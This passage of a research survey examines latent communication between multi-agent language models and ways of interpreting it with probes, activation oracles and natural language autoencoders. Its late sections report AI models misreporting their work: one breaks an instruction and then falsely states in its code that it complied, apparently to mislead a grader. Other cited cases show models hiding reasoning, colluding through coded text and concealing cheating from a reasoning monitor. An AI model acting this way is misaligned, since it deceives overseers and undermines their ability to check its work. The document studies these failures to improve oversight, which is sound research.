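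Ognev and colleagues instead train one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of features. Half the time in training, the active features are selected using all four models together. The other half, they are selected using one model picked at random and applied to all four. The dictionary is also trained to use the features from any one model's activations to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

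The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variation in the activations, and separate dictionaries explained 83.1 per cent. But the shared dictionary's features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The training method rewards some of this agreement. It doesn't directly reward agreement in meaning, but the descriptions of features still transferred between models.

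Gemma's inclusion is interesting because a larger Gemma model had failed Kim and colleagues' test. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different model sizes and methods. But the failure may be partly due to the simple linear map rather than a lack of common features.

### Evidence against relying on a match

Activations similar to the receiving model's own may still be useless to it. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map to convert activations from a model with 160 million parameters into those of a model with 410 million, from the same family and with the same tokenizer. The converted activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own, where 1 means the same direction. They then inserted the converted activations at one layer while the receiver answered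 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

| What the receiver got | Answers containing the right answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8 |
| Text from the sender | 8.3 |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.8 |
| Converted states, added weakly | 9.3 |
| Converted states, replacing its own | 0.3 |
| Converted states, rescaled and replacing its own | 0.8 |
| Converted states from another question, replacing its own | 0.6 |

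The small gain from adding the converted states could be chance. A large gain would have been surprising anyway, because the sender was the weaker model and had seen the same question. The damage from replacing the receiver's states is better evidence against relying on similarity. The converted states were far too short (a length of about 0.85, compared with 69), but correcting this barely helped. Reinserting the receiver's own states did no harm, so the insertion itself didn't cause the damage.

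A cosine similarity of 0.97 still allows an angle of about 14 degrees between a state and the correct one. If the state has the right length, its error includes a component perpendicular to the correct state of about 24 per cent of that length. This can make the answer wrong if the later layers depend on differences in that direction.

Kim and colleagues had better results when they inserted converted states into other models. The next token matched the receiving model's own choice 72 to 88 per cent of the time, more often than the two original models agreed with each other. But they replaced only the last token's state, and the receiving model had already processed the rest of the text itself, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced the states for the whole prompt. The answerer in the lease example has never seen the lease, so it could not rely on its own states for the text.

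### One name for a feature in two agents

Suppose the reader and the answerer run on different models, and a shared dictionary labels feature 812 "notice period" in both. The label is evidence that similar text activates the feature in each model. To use the label in an explanation, a researcher also needs to know whether the feature has the expected effect in each model. It might help the reader select the clause but only affect the wording of the answerer's reply.

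*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes an operation that could serve as a test. 

The paper uses one model's steering vector to change another model's behaviour. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The method converts the first model's activations into the second model's space, applies the second model's steering vector there, and converts the resulting change back. If the answerer's "notice period" direction changed the reader's behaviour in the expected way, that would support using the same name in both models. The maps that convert the activations can connect one layer to several others, so they also avoid C2C's fixed pairs of layers.

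A shared dictionary may also leave out the features that matter most. If about 24 of 32 active features match, the mistake about the special case might depend on one of the 8 in each model that don't. Both studies used activations from ordinary text, at one chosen layer of each model. A full attribution graph would need features at every layer and for the latent messages, so its transcoders would have to match in many more places.

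### Access to the models

All these methods require the models' activations, and most require gradients too. Users of a closed model normally only send and receive text through its API. Du and colleagues acknowledge that Interlat may not work with such models because their hidden states are inaccessible. If even one agent in a group is closed, gradients stop there, and a researcher can only change that agent's input and observe its output.

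The company that runs the model could build a differentiable collective from its own models and explain it internally, but an outside auditor couldn't check the explanation without similar access. In principle, the company could keep its weights private while accepting latent messages and returning gradients for them. That would reveal more about the model than text does, so the company might refuse.

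### Copies of one checkpoint

Building every agent from the same checkpoint (one saved set of weights) can avoid most of the mismatch. The copies then have the same tokenizer, shape, position encoding and features, and one set of transcoders could serve them all. LatentMAS, LMNet and DiffMAS all use copies. Copies can also share weights in memory, so four agents built from a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each need 64 GB for weights, compared with 256 GB for four different models of that size.

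This addresses the problem of dissimilar models well, and C2C's results suggest that it may not reduce accuracy much, since a different sender added only 1.6 points over a copy. But it excludes groups that combine models with different strengths. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* lists this restriction to compatible checkpoints as a drawback of passing caches directly. Du and colleagues also cite findings that groups of different models often do better than groups of copies, partly because their errors are less alike. A critic copied from the reader, for example, might misread the special case in the same way.

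Using copies of one model also doesn't reduce the number of backward passes or the activations recorded for each one. Two copies with different prompts can use the same feature differently. A "thirty days" feature might lead the reader to report the clause and a critic to object to it, so a researcher would still have to test the feature's effect in each role.

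## Whether people can read what the agents pass on

Testing a feature's effect in each agent shows which agents influence which, but not always what information they pass on. Suppose patching shows that twenty entries in the reader's cache caused the answerer to reply "thirty". If those entries mean "the notice period is thirty days", the reader picked the wrong clause. If they mean "thirty days in a special case", the reader passed on the condition and the answerer ignored it. Replacing the entries could change the answer in either case.

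People can sometimes predict the effect of a message they can't read. Gazzaev and colleagues did this with their diffusion agents. They present the result as evidence of hidden communication and don't claim that the agents have a human-readable language. But they already knew which fact to change, and someone investigating a wrong answer usually doesn't know that.

### LMNet's messages in words

Wu and colleagues tried to read the messages inside LMNet, their layered network of fourteen copies of one small model. They put these message vectors through the output layer that a language model normally uses to pick its next word. This method is called the logit lens when it is applied to vectors from the middle of a model.

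The researchers examined a single problem, the first in GSM8K's test set, which LMNet answered correctly as 18. The vectors entering the intermediate models were unreadable. For most tokens, many words had nearly equal scores, and when the researchers took the highest-scoring word, the result wasn't English.

The intermediate models' outputs often turned into meaningful sentences. The answer 18 first appeared at one of the four models in the second layer, and every later model gave the same sentence as the final output. Some intermediate models, especially early ones, gave shorter or incoherent text. Wu and colleagues think these models gather the important information at the first few positions.

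The LMNet paper attributes the unreadable inputs partly to the fact that LMNet adds incoming messages together, which hides the original messages, just as a sum of 10 could come from 4 and 6 or from 3 and 7. Training also changed the models, the edge modules and the embeddings at the same time, so the inputs could drift away from the embeddings of real words. The outputs stayed closer to words because all fourteen models share their weights, and training taught the last one to write text. A collective of different models would not have this advantage.

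However, the models did not pass on these readable sentences when LMNet solved the problem. To get a sentence from an intermediate model, the researchers cut off all the later layers and the other models in the same layer, then fed the model's output back to the start of the network one token at a time. In the complete network, where the final model supplies each new word, they found no readable sentences in the intermediate outputs.

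The early 18 therefore shows that two models and the link between them could solve this problem on their own. It doesn't show that the complete network solved it at that point and passed the result on, since later models may have worked it out again. To test this, a researcher could change a number in the problem so that the answer becomes 20, copy the second-layer model's output from that run into the original run, and see whether the final answer changes. Even then, a test on one problem could not show how the network usually works.

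Wu and colleagues also compared the weights of the forty edge modules, using statistics such as the spread of the weights and the largest and smallest singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch or shrink a vector. The modules differed from one another and from their random starting values, but no group of them stood out. The researchers conclude that training used the whole fully connected structure and did not reduce it to a chain or a tree.

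The statistics can make two edges look equally important when only one transmits anything. For example, suppose one edge's matrix turns (x, y) into (2x, 0) and another's turns it into (0, 2y). Both matrices have singular values of 2 and 0, but for the message (1, 0), the first outputs (2, 0) and the second outputs (0, 0). Switching off each edge in turn would be a better test of their importance, and would take only forty extra runs per problem.

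### HyLaT's two channels

In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent sends six latent vectors in place of its written reasoning, followed by a short answer in words. In the main experiments, three copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model debated each question over two rounds. They averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 58.4 per cent for agents trained on the same data to write everything out. Tokens per question fell from 505 to 72.

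With this design, an operator could see that the reader had answered "thirty" but not which clause it had relied on. Mou and colleagues studied the hidden part by listing the tokens that received the most attention at four steps of one debate about how people feel when a man hugs strangers. In the first round, the latent vectors drew mainly on keywords from the question and instructions. In the second, they drew mainly on the other agent's latent vectors, while the written answer drew on the other agent's text and the agent's own latent vectors.

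Mou and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that information passes through the latent vectors, but they caution that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations. Their own list supports the caution, since the marker that opens the text is among the most attended tokens at all four steps even though it is the same for every question. An entry's effect also depends on its value. An entry with attention 0.6 and value 0.01 contributes 0.006, far less than the 0.2 contributed by an entry with attention 0.1 and value 2.

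They also collected 180 latent vectors from the last round for each of five datasets. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, two directions accounted for 70.5 per cent of the variance. Vectors from the same dataset formed clusters, although the model had received no dataset labels.

Mou and colleagues infer that the vectors are organized by meaning rather than surface form. But the datasets also differ in form, since some ask for a yes or no and others offer several options, so the clusters could reflect either. Knowing a message's topic is also much less than knowing what it says. A cluster might show that the reader's message is about a lease, while the difference between thirty and sixty days is in the other 29.5 per cent of the variance or missing altogether.

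Moderate random noise in the latent vectors hardly affected accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the text channel, which still delivered the answers intact. But accuracy would also hold up if the vectors contributed little. Testing mismatched latent vectors, or having agents send only their short answers, would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports neither test. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent channel "remains opaque".

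### Probes and written descriptions

Researchers have better ways to read the hidden states of single models. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. To build one for the lease example, a researcher could collect the reader's messages for a thousand leases with known notice periods and fit

P(thirty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is part of the message and training sets w and b. Anyone can check the probe on new leases. But it only answers the question it was trained on, and the answerer may not use a fact that the probe can find.

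In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. In one demonstration, one of these oracles revealed the secret word that a model was hinting at but had learned never to say. With a working oracle, an operator could ask which clause the reader's message relied on.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles often invent details or give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that. For example, an oracle that recovered the lease from the reader's cache could explain the notice clause correctly without revealing which clause the reader had picked.

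Bauer and colleagues improved the training, but their oracles still hallucinate frequently. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold. The researchers expect oracles to be especially valuable for models that reason in latent steps, which would include many of the agents discussed here.

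*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't need a list of questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into an English description, and another, the reconstructor, turns it back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

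The descriptions can identify real causes. In one experiment, the description of an activation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the difference to change the activation. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings.

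But details in the descriptions are often false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The theme of the reader's message would be a lease and its notice rules, but an operator already knows that and needs the details.

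Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the details matter to the reconstruction. Let r(z) be the quality of the reconstruction from description z, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test a claim c, Dingeto replaced it with a false alternative and computed

r(z) − r(z with c replaced)

If changing "thirty" to "sixty" leaves r unchanged, a high score is no evidence that "thirty" is right. In a test of a published verbalizer for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, r averaged 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims measurably affected it. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. The verbalizer is only partly responsible, since much of the detail was apparently missing from the activations. Probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic.

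Training may also push the descriptions towards the topic. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. The verbalizer therefore starts by summarizing the input rather than describing what the model is doing with it.

A description can also identify the right activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

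There is also evidence that the descriptions contain more than a summary of the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could guess facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had but did not use when asked directly.

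No published work seems to have used an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder to read messages between agents. One difficulty would be that joint training can change the model that the verbalizer learned to describe. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used verbalizers trained on the original models to describe versions fine-tuned to conceal a word, and the descriptions contained that word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also found that verbalizers still worked after light fine-tuning, and that reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest of four models.

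A verbalizer might therefore still work after the LoRA training in DiffMAS. But the message is a KV cache, which contains keys and values from every layer, and a verbalizer takes a hidden state from only one layer. A researcher could apply the verbalizer to the hidden states that the sender used to compute the cache, but would have to test whether the description covers the part of the cache that the receiver uses.

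### What a text transcript records

Liu writes that the field has settled on a compromise in which agents give final answers and justifications in natural language but exchange latent messages with each other. Some errors occur in those exchanges. If the reader agent sends the wrong clause in latent form, a readable final answer won't show where the error came from.

Text can also misstate a model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In another case, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution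 graph supported this.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but nothing in its text did.

These examples come from audits and a deliberately artificial test, so they don't show how often text misleads. Bauer and colleagues think that in many settings, someone could get the same insight from reading the written reasoning as from asking an oracle.

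More importantly, a message between agents has a different role from a model's account of its own reasoning. If the reader writes "The notice period is thirty days", the sentence may not reveal why the reader picked that clause, but it is exactly what the answerer received. If the message is wrong, the operator can see that the error occurred before the answerer began. With a latent message, the operator would need a probe or a verbalizer to learn that.

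Text can contain hidden messages too. Dingeto cites research in which language models learned to collude through ordinary-looking text. This limits what people can learn from a transcript, but only when models have developed such a code. A latent message is hard to read even when no agent is hiding anything.

### Training messages to be readable

The best reply available to an optimist is that engineers could train latent messages to be readable. They would add a second term to the training objective:

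L = L_answer + λ·L_read

L_answer is the error in the final answer. L_read is the error of a decoder that has to recover something from the message, such as the notice period, and λ sets its importance. Because the message m is continuous, its gradient is

∂L_answer/∂m + λ·∂L_read/∂m

so the reader can learn to send something that is both useful to the answerer and readable by a person. Wu and colleagues suggest a version of this for LMNet, in which selected intermediate models would also learn to produce written reasoning steps, where such steps are available. They expect it to make the network more transparent but have not tested it.

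In a related step of HyLaT's training, the model answers each question once with written reasoning and once with latent vectors. Training then pulls the latent run's hidden states just before the answer towards the written run's, at every layer. This ties the latent vectors to the written reasoning at only one position. If two lines of reasoning both end in "thirty", they may leave similar states there, so we can't tell from a match which one the vectors encode.

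Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains a model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. During training, small linear classifiers called probes predict the facts from the activations, and their error becomes part of the model's training objective. Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes, trained separately from the first ones, ranked a case where a word was present above one where it was absent 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent without RECAP. Any loss in the model's language ability was too small to measure.

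The benefit was limited to the chosen words and faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. With 512 chosen words, the model clearly lost language ability. A verbalizer trained on the RECAP model also did much worse than the probes. Only 44 to 46 per cent of the words it gave were correct, although this was far better than the 6 per cent without RECAP.

RECAP needs gradients only inside the model that holds the facts, so engineers could also use it on a reader that sends text. A differentiable link adds the first term of the gradient above, so training can adjust the message to reduce the answerer's error, while reducing the decoder's error keeps the message readable.

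The decoder and the answerer may use different parts of the message. Suppose the message has two parts, m₁ and m₂. Training could make the decoder read "sixty" correctly from m₁ while the answerer relies on m₂ and replies "thirty". L_read would be zero, and an operator would wrongly conclude that the reader had sent the right information and the answerer had mishandled it. Dingeto acknowledges that RECAP shows what a model stores rather than what it uses. In one check, patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

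Training an explanation to score well can also make it false. Dingeto trained verbalizers and reconstructors together on artificial texts in which every fact was known, and they developed private codes in all five standard runs. For example, a verbalizer might write "the lease mentions a garden" whenever the notice period is thirty days and "a garage" whenever it is sixty. A reconstructor that has learned the code can rebuild the activation, so the description scores well even if the lease mentions neither. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent.

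Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a good paraphrase would keep the garden and the garage, so a code based on false facts could still work after paraphrasing.

Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not solve the problem. Dingeto found that the verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Dingeto cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning led it to conceal its cheating rather than become honest.

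Engineers can guard against this by changing the content the decoder reads and checking that the receiver's answer changes with it. Gazzaev and colleagues came close to this with their larger model, Dream-7B. They first trained the messages with a classifier that had to recover the requested item or its code, then froze the sender's side and trained the receiver's side separately. The receiver's answers tracked every change to the code, so the messages contained the information the classifier was meant to recover, and the receiver used it.

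This success didn't require a gradient to pass from the receiver's answer back into the sender, and it came on a task where the researchers knew in advance what each message had to contain. Initial attempts to reuse the trained link on other tasks brought no detectable benefit. To do the same for leases, engineers would have to decide which facts the messages must keep readable, including whether the special case applies, then train and test the link for each one.
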